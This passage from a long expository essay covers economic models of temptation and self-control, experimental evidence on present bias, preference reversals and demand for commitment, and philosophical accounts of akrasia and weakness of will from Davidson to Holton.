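People may also avoid options for fear of guilt or shame, and *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2010) includes this motive in its survey of these models. For example, someone might cross the road to avoid a charity collector because she would be ashamed to keep her money in front of him. She wants to remove giving from her menu, and the formula for the burger fits her just as well. If keeping her money has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, and giving has a *u* and a *v* of 2, then she keeps her money when she meets the collector, but the encounter lowers her utility by 2.

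### Is anyone in these models weak-willed?

When the burger's *v* is 4, giving in leaves the woman with 2 and resisting would leave her with 1. She eats the burger because resisting isn't worth the effort, much as a walker might turn back because of heavy rain. Neither seems weak-willed. People usually criticise someone for giving in when she should have held out, but this woman always holds out when it is worth the effort.

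Choosing the burger doesn't go against her better judgment, even though *u* ranks salad first, because *u* measures how good each meal would be if it were the only one available. At the mixed restaurant she also has to account for the effort of resisting, and once she does, the burger comes out ahead.

Gul and Pesendorfer can at least describe weakness of will as a trait. On their definition, one person has more self-control than another if she exercises it with every menu where the other does, so a weak-willed person is someone who finds resisting comparatively hard. This is useful for comparing people, but it doesn't identify any particular choice, such as eating a burger, as a failure. Even when temptation is overwhelming, the person's behaviour looks more like compulsion than akrasia. She picks what tempts her most and ranks the result low, as an akratic person might, but resisting is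 too hard for her, whereas akratic action is free.

In B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's 2004 model of addiction, cues sometimes put the addict into a "hot" mode in which he takes the drug regardless of what he would otherwise want. We can call taking the drug in this mode a mistake. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that we could learn much from choices alone about whether someone regrets a mistake or regrets that self-control was unusually hard that day. If preferences are states of mind, there may still be a real difference, because only the second person thought at the time that giving in was worth it.

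### What do *u* and *v* measure?

The woman at the restaurant and the woman avoiding the collector have the same numbers, but we would describe one as tempted and the other as ashamed. Dekel and colleagues accept that nobody can prove from a person's choices that she was tempted. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2025) lets people rank acts of choosing directly, but likewise stresses that choices don't uniquely reveal the feelings that go with them.

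Choices of menu may not even reveal what a person expects to do. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, points out that different theories can fit the same choices of menu and imply different beliefs about later behaviour. The woman was indifferent between the mixed restaurant and a one-third chance of a salad. On Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, she is certain to eat the salad, but resisting temptation lowers her utility by 2. She might instead think that she has a one-third chance of choosing the salad and that resisting, when she manages it, doesn't lower her utility at all. Watching what she eats would help to distinguish these explanations, but even if she ate salad every day, she might have been too pessimistic about herself when she chose the menu.

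An economist who accepts the revealed preference view can reply that *u* and *v* are meant to summarise how a person ranks menus, not to describe parts of the mind. An ordinary utility function summarises how a traveller ranks cities in the same way. Researchers can test the axioms by asking people to choose between menus, as some have in the laboratory. If temptation and shame lead to the same choices, an economist who wants to know how many people will pay for a smaller menu doesn't need to distinguish them.

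This reply works for forecasting, but a friend who wanted to help would need to know more. He might hide the burgers from one woman without thinking he should keep charity collectors away from the other.

Evidence about the mind can also improve the forecasts. Fudenberg and Levine based their assumption of a rising cost of self-control partly on the memory experiment, and that assumption leads to a prediction that Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms rule out. Suppose people choose between cake and fruit, knowing they have only a one-in-ten chance of getting the dessert they pick. Independence implies that they should choose as they would if they were sure to get it. But if the cost of self-control rises faster than the pleasure forgone, more of them should choose the fruit, because the expected pleasure they forgo falls to a tenth and the cost of forgoing it falls even further.

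## What do experiments show about reversals and commitment?

Researchers usually test for preference reversals by asking people to choose something in advance and then letting them choose again when the time comes. To find out whether people foresee their reversals, researchers also offer them ways to make the first choice binding.

### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) ran the best-known test of this kind. They offered free snacks to workers at banks, shops, a hospital and other places in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery in a week. A week later, the researchers returned with plenty of every snack and, without warning, let people choose again.

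Of the 200 participants, 99 chose fruit in advance. About 70% of these switched to an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them, while only about 5% of the others switched to fruit. In the end, about 17% of all participants took fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were by visiting them either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

| Hungry when choosing in advance | Hungry at delivery | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched |
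|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11 of 50 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 23 of 50 | 82% |
| Yes | No | 28 of 50 | 69% |
| No | No | 37 of 50 | 62% |

People choosing in advance took some account of how hungry they would be later, but their hunger at the time also influenced them. Someone who has just had lunch seems to underestimate how much she will want a chocolate bar at five o'clock. This mistake can't explain the switches in the first and last rows. Those people were about equally hungry on both occasions, so they could have predicted their later wishes from their current ones, yet most of those who had chosen fruit switched.

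Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to present bias. In the beta-delta model, present bias can reverse a choice between two snacks even when both arrive at the same time. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of utility when you eat it and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 at each time. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so you choose the chocolate. A week earlier, all the utility is in the future and counts half, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and you choose the fruit.

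The earlier plans may still have had some effect. Among people who were not hungry at delivery, about 15 out of 50 took fruit if they had also been full when they planned, compared with about 9 out of 50 if they had been hungry. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but it is what we would expect if some people stick to a plan when their desires change.

### Work and money

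Most experiments on present bias have used money, which is a worse test than something people consume right away, such as snacks. A person who receives $20 today need not spend it today, and if she wants to spend $20 today she may be able to borrow it. Her choices between earlier and later payments may therefore reflect her bank balance more than her impatience.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, compared money with effort. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of dull work, copying out blurry Greek letters and playing short games of Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates. Doing one task fewer in the second week might mean doing half a task more in the third, or one and a half. In the second week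 they divided the same work again. The researchers then picked one of the decisions at random, and participants had to carry it out to earn a $100 bonus at the end.

The main analysis covers 80 people. They assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when choosing in advance, and 24.1, about 9% fewer, when that week came. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for choices between immediate cash and cash three weeks later. The estimate for cash is indistinguishable from no present bias.

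Individuals varied a lot around these averages. An estimated 56% of people were present-biased about effort, but 29% had the opposite bias and preferred to do more of the work immediately than they had planned. For money, the figures were 33% and 17%. People who were present-biased about money were not noticeably more likely to be present-biased about effort, so it would be unwise to infer how someone will handle work from her choices about money.

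Halevy (2015) objects in *Time Consistency* that the conditions changed between the two decisions about effort. Participants made the first in the laboratory and the second online. The first also had a one-in-ten chance of counting, compared with nine in ten for the second, and people may treat unlikely consequences differently from likely ones.

Risk could also have hidden some present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. He found far more present bias when a decision's consequence was certain as well as immediate. If he is right, experiments that carry out only one randomly chosen decision tend to underestimate how much people favour the present.

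Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of present bias in a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. They found that people are present-biased on average, but estimates vary widely between studies. The type of reward explained more of this variation than any other factor, although the difference between money and other rewards shrank when they corrected for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results.

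### When tastes change with the calendar

Many experimenters test for present bias by asking all their questions on one day. They find that some people would take $100 today over $105 next week, but would wait for the $105 if both payments were a month later. Halevy shows that these answers don't imply that people will change their minds once the month has passed.

He separates three properties. Preferences are *stationary* if delaying two payments by the same length of time never changes how a person ranks them. They are *time-invariant* if she would answer a question such as whether to take $100 now or $105 in a week the same way on any date. They are *time-consistent* if she ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever we ask, which is dynamic consistency applied to payments. Any two of these properties imply the third. An experimenter who asks questions on only one day tests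 stationarity, and can learn about consistency only by assuming time invariance.

Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whose weekly classes made it easy to collect their payments. He asked each student for the smallest amount they would accept a week later instead of $100. The students answered for $100 due immediately and for $100 due in four weeks. Four weeks later, they answered again for $100 due immediately. The dollar amounts below are invented to illustrate each pattern, and the last column gives the number of students out of 117.

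| | Now or in a week | Week 4 or 5, asked now | Week 4 or 5, asked in week 4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | $103 | $103 | $103 | 41 |
| Only time-invariant | $106 | $103 | $106 | 12 |
| Only stationary | $103 | $103 | $106 | 25 |
| Only time-consistent | $106 | $103 | $103 | 15 |
| None of the three | $103 | $105 | $107 | 24 |

The beta-delta model predicts the pattern in the second row, provided that the person's β and δ stay the same. Only three of the 12 students in that row were more impatient about immediate payments, and the other nine were more patient. The third row had twice as many students as the second, and they looked consistent on the first day but then changed their minds.

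Of the 117 students, 61 changed their earlier choice, and 37 of those (61%) moved towards the immediate payment. That share is not far enough above half to rule out chance. Halevy got similar results from another 59 students who did not know they would be choosing again.

He suggests that many of the students who changed their minds were short of cash in a particular week. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two dates, and 18 of them had moved towards the present. A student who has to pay her rent on Friday may sensibly refuse to wait for an extra $10. The students in the fourth row may instead have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay. If so, they would have wanted more money to give up an immediate payment, but would have had no reason to depart from their plan later.

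Halevy's results are evidence against beta-delta discounting as a general account of how people change their minds about money. They are weaker evidence against it for food or work, since someone who strongly favours immediate pleasure may not care much when she is paid.

### Could people have learned something?

Dynamically consistent people may still abandon a plan if they learn something relevant, and they can learn a lot in a week, including how they feel on the afternoon itself.

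Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this possibility can explain even frequent reversals. Suppose you prefer chocolate to fruit by 1 unit of utility on four afternoons out of five. On the fifth, you feel so full that you prefer fruit by 5 units. When you order a week ahead, you don't know which kind of afternoon it will be. The expected advantage of fruit is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so you order fruit. You will then switch to chocolate four times out of five, even though your preferences are consistent.

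Strack and Taubinsky use this example to produce numbers much like those from Amsterdam. Suppose that 35% of people are in your position and that the other 65% have the same tastes but already know how they will feel. All of the first group and a fifth of the second will order fruit, or 48% of the total. On the day, only 20% will eat it, because 28% switch from fruit to chocolate and nobody switches the other way.

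They also prove a general result for options that lie along a scale, such as hours of work, when each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Revised choices then contradict consistent expected utility maximisation only if she ranks two options one way in advance and the opposite way on every later occasion. Experimenters rarely observe such an extreme reversal.

Estimates of β are equally sensitive to what people might have learned. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who plans to do half of a job on each of two days. When the first day comes, she chooses to do only 45% of the job that day on average, though the share varies. Suppose the unpleasantness of work rises with the cube of the amount she does. If the difficulty of working on one day is unrelated to the difficulty on the other, her choices imply a β of 0.67. If a hard first day tends to mean a hard second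 day, they imply a β of 1.11, which would mean that she favours the future.

Circumstances seem to matter a great deal. If people switched only because some are more present-biased than others, the same people should switch every time. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran two grocery delivery programmes in which customers chose foods in advance and could exchange them at delivery, as they often did. But when the researchers measured each person's shift towards unhealthy food twice, the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that lasting differences between people therefore explain 4% to 11% of the variation in food switching, and at most 2% of the variation in Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment.

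Even so, the present bias remains. Passing moods explain why a given person switches on one day and not another, but moods alone don't easily explain why people in most of these experiments switch towards whatever is pleasant now. Strack and Taubinsky agree that this pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They also describe an experiment that could show whether people who switch snacks are inconsistent or were only uncertain about what they would want. Suppose we ask how much you would pay, much later, to get the snack you prefer. In advance, you would pay $1 to have fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, you would pay $1 for chocolate four times out of five and $5 for fruit the fifth time. On average, fruit is then worth only 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to you than chocolate. If you were consistent and had only been uncertain, the average would have been $1. The argument assumes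 that hunger doesn't change what the later money is worth to you, which is reasonable for small sums.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used a design of this sort in 2019, asking people how much work they would do for various amounts of money, all payable later. People agreed to do less when the work was immediate, and Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at about 0.83. This is better evidence of present bias than the snack choices, because the chance of a bad day would not by itself lower the estimate.

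Reversals of some kind are therefore common. About a third of people in Amsterdam switched from fruit to something worse, about a third of Halevy's students moved towards immediate cash, and just over half of the workers in Berkeley put off some of their tasks. Some of these people will have switched because they were tired or needed the money, so the figures are upper limits on how many switched because of present bias. Someone who planned to eat chocolate and did so may also be present-biased, but her choices would not show it.

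### Who accepts commitment?

A sophisticated person who expects a harmful reversal has a reason to precommit, while someone who merely expects to learn something has a reason not to. Offering people commitment therefore seems a good way to distinguish them, and several such offers have been popular.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, reports an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than among those who didn't. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money suggested present bias were more likely to open an account. This fits sophisticated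 present bias, although a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for a loan.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a stricter contract. Smokers paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test and forfeited the money to charity if they failed. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who signed, about a quarter of them passed because of the contract. Smokers who were rational addicts in Becker and Murphy's sense would have had no use for it.

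Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan also found demand for commitment in the workplace. They let workers choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a daily target and paid nothing extra if they met it. Workers chose this contract about 35% of the time.

Augenblick and colleagues compared participants' demand for commitment with their earlier reversals. In the fourth week, they let participants decide whether their advance division of the work or their later one should be more likely to count. When neither option cost anything, 59% chose commitment by favouring the advance division. As the theory of sophisticated present bias predicts, these people had reversed more in the first round. They had cut the immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks when they chose again, compared with 0.9 for everyone else.

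Hardly any of them would pay for it, though. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91% of participants preferred flexibility, while 90% chose commitment when they were paid 25 cents to do so. Present bias can make people reluctant to pay, as in Laibson's example, and a few tasks of less than a minute each are not worth much. But people who value two options almost equally may also choose between them more or less at random.

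Sadoff and colleagues found the opposite pattern with food. When they offered to make customers' advance choices binding, about half accepted, but those who accepted had generally been more consistent beforehand than those who declined. The researchers suggest that people with the greatest self-control problems are less likely to be aware of them. If so, a voluntary commitment scheme will miss many of the people it could help most.

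### Commitments in both directions

People may accept commitment contracts for reasons other than a wish to control their future behavior. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and four co-authors offered 1,248 gym members some contracts that rewarded them only if they went to the gym often enough, and others that rewarded them only if they went less than a certain amount. Someone who expects to be lazy might want the first kind, but the second kind would only discourage her from exercising. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer.

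It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would explain both choices. Carrera and colleagues argue that people don't know exactly what such a contract is worth to them, so some accept it by mistake. Others may accept because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because the contract sounds like something a sensible person would sign. The researchers also found that information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. If people signed mainly because they were aware of this inconsistency, the information should have increased demand.

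The contracts got people to exercise more, but Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering them made people worse off on average, because many who signed then failed to exercise often enough and lost the reward.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. A smoker may turn down a deposit contract because she wrongly expects to quit without it, or because she correctly expects to fail even with it. She may also worry that she will need the money in an emergency. So the 11% sign-up rate in the Philippines is not a good estimate of how many smokers foresee their reversals, and the 59% rate in Berkeley is no better for people with chores.

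### How many people foresee their reversals?

Comparing what people expect to do with what they then do is more informative. Le Yaouanq did this for forgetfulness. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, they compared this arrangement with a lottery that gave the prize with a fixed probability whatever they did. Someone who is indifferent between the two when the lottery has a 70% chance presumably expects to remember on seven days out of ten.

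By this measure, 56% of participants were too optimistic, 29% were about right and 15% were too pessimistic. Most of the optimists still expected to forget sometimes, so they were only partly naive. People may be better or worse at predicting whether they will forget to log in than whether they will give in to temptation, but the method could be used for any behaviour that an experimenter can count.

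Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied temptation in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their future use of social media and similar apps. Participants given this option used those apps about 16% less. A person with no self-control problem would have had little reason to set limits that would later restrict her. Participants foresaw the problem but not its full size, since they tended to underestimate how much they would use their phones.

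Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That number depends on their model, which assumes a particular form of present bias and lets use become a habit. The reduction in use doesn't depend on the model. It is also harder to attribute to confusion than signing a contract is, because participants could loosen their limits from one day to the next and mostly kept them.

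According to Strack and Taubinsky, researchers who estimate both present bias and people's awareness of it typically find that people are only partly aware of their bias. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of people who foresee their reversals, and that share probably depends on how often they have faced the same temptation.

### Reversals, self-control costs and mistakes

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory implies that some people want a smaller menu even though they expect to resist temptation. Séverine Toussaert tested this in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (2018). Participants had to do a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story instead of concentrating. They ranked having no access to the story, having to read it, and being free to choose.

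Between a quarter and a third of the participants in Toussaert's experiment ranked having no access to the story first, a free choice second and the story itself last. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner ranks her restaurants the same way when she expects to resist temptation, whereas in Strotz's theory anyone who is sure what she will do is indifferent between two of the three arrangements. Toussaert then assigned the arrangements by a random draw, so some of those who wanted no access were given the free choice, and almost all of them resisted.

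This is the best evidence so far that some people want to avoid the effort of resisting. It isn't conclusive because, as Le Yaouanq points out, people may also rank menus this way if they are unsure whether they will resist. But almost nobody gave in, so people who ranked menus this way out of uncertainty would have been too pessimistic, and pessimists were the smallest group in his experiment.

Revised choices alone don't show why people depart from their plans. Suppose a worker planned to do 27 tasks today and does 24. She may be present-biased, she may have slept badly, or she may have underestimated how long each task would take. She may also have wanted to do all 27 throughout but found it too much effort to stay off her phone.

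More elaborate experiments can rule out some of these explanations. If the worker regularly asks for more pay when the work is immediate, the reason isn't a bad night. Asking her to predict her own output would show whether she misjudged it. Paying to have her phone taken away, even on days when she would not have used it, would show that she dislikes having to resist it. Researchers have used each of these methods separately, so they can say that present bias, self-control costs and mistakes all occur. To say how much each contributes to everyday procrastination, they would need to use the methods together on the same people.

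Even a combined experiment would leave out part of what people mean by weakness of will. Researchers observe what the worker planned, predicted and did, but they don't usually ask whether she thought, as she reached for her phone, that she ought to keep working.

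## Can a person knowingly act against her better judgment?

Suppose a worker says that she ought to keep working and that she could, but that she is picking up her phone anyway. Most people would believe her, though philosophers since Socrates have doubted that anyone can knowingly act against her better judgment.

A standard example comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Sam is sitting up late with a bottle of wine. Another glass would cheer him up, but it would also give him a headache, and he has important work to do in the morning. Sam concludes that he would do better to stop, then pours the glass. Philosophers call his conclusion his *better judgment* because it is a judgment about which option is better overall, even if it is a bad judgment.

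### Three principles

In 1970, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts, Donald Davidson argued that the puzzle arises from principles that all look true:

1. If a person wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do A than B, then she wants to do A more than B.
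3. People sometimes act intentionally against their better judgment.

The second principle implies that Sam wants to stop more than he wants to drink. The first then implies that he will stop, unless he neither stops nor drinks intentionally. Together they seem to contradict the third principle, although Davidson was "absolutely certain" that actions against one's better judgment exist.

Socrates rejected the third principle. In Plato's *Protagoras* he says that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in 1952. He argued that "I ought to stop" is meant to guide conduct by answering the question "What shall I do?", and that only a command to oneself, such as "Let me stop", answers that question. Anyone who accepts that he ought to stop must therefore accept the command, and sincerely accepting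 a command to do something now means doing it if one can. On this view, if Sam can stop and doesn't, he doesn't really think he ought to.

Hare explained away apparent cases of akrasia in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do what they think best, as he thought Medea was. Others say "I ought to stop" but mean only that most people would say they should. J. L. Austin, who wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," described a case that seems to fit neither explanation. At a college dinner, the ice cream comes in exactly one portion per person, and he helps himself to two, without snatching them or wolfing them down.

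If judgments about what is best had no special connection with action, Austin's view would be easy to accommodate, but choosing what one thinks worst would be no odder, as Hare pointed out, than picking up a stone that isn't the roundest one nearby. Bratman adds that thinking about what is best would then matter to our decisions only if we happened to care about it, as with thinking about what is chic. Davidson wanted to preserve the connection between judgment and action while allowing that akrasia is possible.

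### Davidson's two kinds of judgment

Davidson's solution depends on the logical form of the judgments people make when they weigh up reasons. Sam might make these four:

- In view of the pleasure, drinking is better than stopping.
- In view of the headache and tomorrow's work, stopping is better than drinking.
- In view of all these considerations together, stopping is better than drinking.
- Drinking is better than stopping.

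Sam can accept the first two judgments without contradicting himself, because each is *conditional* on certain considerations and neither implies that one option is simply better. The third is also conditional, but on everything Sam considers relevant. Only the fourth is *unconditional*, and it is logically compatible with the third.

Davidson defines akrasia as acting against a judgment about what one's reasons as a whole favour. His first two principles concern only unconditional judgments that one action is better than another, so all three principles can be true. Sam sees that his reasons as a whole favour stopping, but he doesn't conclude that stopping is better. He is like a detective who sees that all the evidence so far points to the Colonel but hasn't yet concluded that the Colonel did it.

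Davidson holds that Sam is still irrational because he violates the *principle of continence*, which tells people to do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare it to the rule that people should believe the hypothesis supported by all their evidence. Sam has a reason to drink, the pleasure. But he has no reason to drink even though he thinks his reasons taken together favour stopping, so he can't fully make sense of what he is doing.

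Bratman's version of the story is a problem for this solution. A friend comes by and asks Sam how he can think it best to drink. Sam says he isn't stupid enough to think that: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He seems to have reached an unconditional conclusion and to be acting against it. Davidson would have to say that Sam, like the detective, has reached only a conditional conclusion. But the detective holds back because new evidence might turn up, and Sam isn't waiting for anything.

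The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that Davidson never committed himself to the exact wording of his first two principles, so his theory may not strictly rule out Sam's case. But it leaves the case unexplained, and most later philosophers have concluded that he accounted for only some akratic actions.

### Wanting and valuing

The phrase "wants more" in the first two principles can mean two things. If it means that a person feels a stronger pull towards one option, the first principle is plausible, but the second is doubtful because people often feel strongly drawn to what they think is worse. If it means that she values one option more highly, the reverse is true.

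Alfred Mele's account of akrasia relies on this difference. He holds that how strongly a want moves someone may not match how highly she rates what she wants. One reason is that a reward that seems close can influence her more than its value warrants. Sam may rate a clear head above another drink and still want the drink more, because it is in front of him. Michael Stocker similarly argues that mood, energy and interest affect whether people pursue what they value.

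In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Julia Haas suggests how people come to act against their better judgment. Research on learning indicates that the mind has at least three systems for choosing, one for hardwired reactions, one for habits and one for deliberation. On the theory Haas adopts, control goes to whichever system is likely to predict value most accurately in that kind of situation, even if another system predicts a better result from a different action. In an example she takes from Davidson, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that on this occasion it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them. On Haas's account, the habit system takes over because his habits are usually reliable in familiar situations.

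The example is useful because it involves no tempting pleasure. Haas's explanation is less certain, because the psychologist Agnes Moors reports in the same discussion that five attempts to find evidence of habit learning in humans failed. She thinks most apparent akrasia is a conflict between goals, such as health and relief from stress. Mele's view doesn't depend on who is right, since it requires only that valuing and motivation can differ.

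### Could Sam have stopped?

If Sam's desire for the wine is stronger than his judgment, it may be unclear why we should call his drinking free. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that we shouldn't. As Tappolet explains in *Weakness of Will*, Watson begins by supposing that Sam could have resisted and asks why he didn't.

Perhaps Sam chose not to resist. But in Watson's view, choosing not to act on a judgment means changing it, so Sam would now think drinking was better, which would make him reckless rather than akratic. Or perhaps he tried to resist but not hard enough. If he thought the effort wasn't worth it, he has again changed his mind, like the diner in the temptation models who eats the burger because resisting would take too much effort. If he underestimated the effort he needed, he made a mistake, which is a different fault. Watson finds no other explanation and concludes that Sam was unable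 to resist.

Watson still distinguishes weakness from compulsion. A weak person gives in to a desire that he could have resisted if he had developed normal self-control, whereas even someone with normal self-control could not resist a compulsive desire. We can blame Sam for failing to develop that self-control, but when he pours the glass he is no freer than an addict.

Michael Smith replies that Sam has the capacity to bring his desires into line with his judgment and fails to exercise it. Watson would ask why he failed. But people sometimes fail, without choosing to, at things they are able to do. A good pianist may miss a note, and we don't conclude that she couldn't have played it. Mele answers that an akratic person can usually do something at the time to weaken the desire, as Sam could by putting the bottle away. This answers Watson only if Sam is free to put the bottle away, and Watson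 could ask the same question about that.

A person who acts against her better judgment may still respond to incentives. The philosopher Neil Levy, writing for the Brains Blog, describes Nessa, who thinks she should be working on a paper but watches Netflix. She would have worked if someone had paid her to, or if there had been less to watch, which makes her unlike someone with an irresistible urge. The example doesn't quite refute Watson, who could say that she is able to resist when someone pays her and unable when nobody does. But on that view people couldn't help almost anything they do, since most of us would have acted differently for enough money.

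### Did Sam change his mind?

Levy (2011) suggests a different way to dissolve the puzzle. In *Resisting ‘Weakness of the Will’*, Levy claims that people who give in to temptation usually experience a *judgment shift*. By the time Sam pours the wine, he thinks that one more glass would be best, but afterwards he returns to his original view and regrets drinking it. Someone who has simply changed her mind, by contrast, keeps her new view and has usually reached it through deliberation.

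Levy's evidence came from experiments on *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, participants who had just watched a funny film without smiling gave up sooner on a second task that required self-control. In one study, participants chose films to watch several days later, and depleted participants picked fewer highbrow ones than the others did. Levy argued that people are only weakly tempted by a distant pleasure, so depletion must have changed the participants' judgment about what to watch. In another study, depleted participants found weak arguments more convincing. Levy concluded that tempted people think of arguments for giving in, and that depleted people fail to reject them.

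This evidence now looks weak. Levy inferred from the other participants' choices what the depleted participants would otherwise have thought best, and a later multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce a depletion effect failed. In the Brains Blog discussion, Levy is no longer confident about depletion and offers another mechanism, which he calls speculative. On this account, an unexpected sign that a reward is available conflicts with the brain's model of the situation, and the brain can remove the conflict by revising the judgment that the reward is off limits. He also now thinks no single mechanism explains every case.

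In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum gives an example that is hard to describe as a judgment shift. A divorce lawyer knows some scandalous stories about a famous client. She has excellent reasons to keep them to herself, understands those reasons well, and has often resisted the temptation to gossip. At a party she tells one of the stories and immediately thinks she has been very stupid. If her judgment shifted, she must have abandoned a well-founded belief and then returned to it, both times without learning anything new. Tenenbaum thinks it is simpler to say that she held the same judgment throughout and acted against it.

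Levy could accept that such a shift would be irrational, since he regards it as a failure to control one's own mind. So the example doesn't prove that the lawyer's judgment stayed the same. But it does undermine the argument that her judgment must have shifted because nobody could be so irrational as to act against it. Both explanations make the lawyer irrational, and nothing in her behaviour favours the more complicated one.

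### Broken resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* and an earlier article from 1999, Richard Holton identifies weakness of will with failure to persist in one's resolutions. On his definition, a person is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises a resolution because of the inclinations she formed it to withstand. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to focus on action against one's better judgment.

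Suppose Sam resolved at dinner to stop after two glasses. At midnight he decides that a third would be best after all, and drinks it. He isn't akratic, because he is doing what he now thinks best, but he is weak-willed by Holton's definition. If he had made no resolution but drank the third glass while thinking he shouldn't, he would be akratic but not weak-willed. The word "unreasonably" in Holton's definition excludes cases such as a runner who resolves to run five miles but stops when she breaks her leg. The definition therefore depends on when it is reasonable to reconsider a resolution, which is a large question.

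Holton's account fits models of changing preferences more easily than Davidson's does. The woman who planned to wait for two apples and then took one may never have acted against her judgment at the time. If she had resolved to wait, Holton could still call her weak-willed. A model with preference reversals can represent her change of plan, but it doesn't determine whether the change was unreasonable.

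Tenenbaum objects that the resolution may make no difference. Someone with a history of heavy drinking judges that he should never drink again, because he has noticed that one social drink always leads to more. At a party he decides that just one beer would be fine. His failing seems the same whether or not he had also resolved to abstain. In Tenenbaum's view, he still acts against his better judgment, which is that he shouldn't trust what he thinks when there is beer in front of him.

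Holton's distinction also implies that someone could show strength of will while acting akratically, a possibility that *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao 2017) explores. For example, a climber who has resolved to reach the summit might come to think she should turn back because of the weather, but force herself to go on.

Holton originally claimed that his definition captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Mele tested this in surveys of students. When he asked them to define the term, about 15% mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. In another survey, 80% agreed that a smoker showed some weakness of will when he thought it best to quit but never decided to.

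May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, replied that the smoker seems to have resolved to make a decision about quitting, so some students may have thought that he broke a resolution. In their own experiments, each participant read one story and rated how strongly they agreed that its main character displayed weakness of will. The first experiment had 97 participants and four stories. Newman eats doughnuts against both his judgment and his plan to diet. Christabel has an affair that she planned but thinks is a bad idea. Rocky decides to play football although he thinks he shouldn't, and then stays away out of fear. Kima has an affair that she both planned and thinks best. The second experiment, with 274 participants, used four versions of a story about a man whose doctor advises him not to skydive. The table gives average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7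 (strongly agree).

| The character acts against | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Judgment only | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Resolution only | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Both factors raised the ratings. The difference between the two middle rows could be due to chance in each experiment. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept of weakness of will has no strict definition. It has typical cases with several features, and people apply the term less readily as those features disappear.

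They suspected that ratings were lower in the second experiment because skydiving is morally neutral. In a third experiment, 117 students rated Phil, who resolves to stay in and read but gives in to his friends and goes out. Ratings were about half a point higher if the friends planned to pick fights with immigrants than if they planned to watch a film. Whether Phil had resolved to read French classics or Nazi texts made no clear difference. The effect of the friends' plans was only just statistically significant and is too small to explain a drop of about a point, so the skydiver's low ratings remain somewhat puzzling. The main result is more secure. Ordinary usage doesn't favour akrasia over broken resolutions, or the reverse, so philosophers who want to discuss one of them need to say which.

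### What does Sam prefer?

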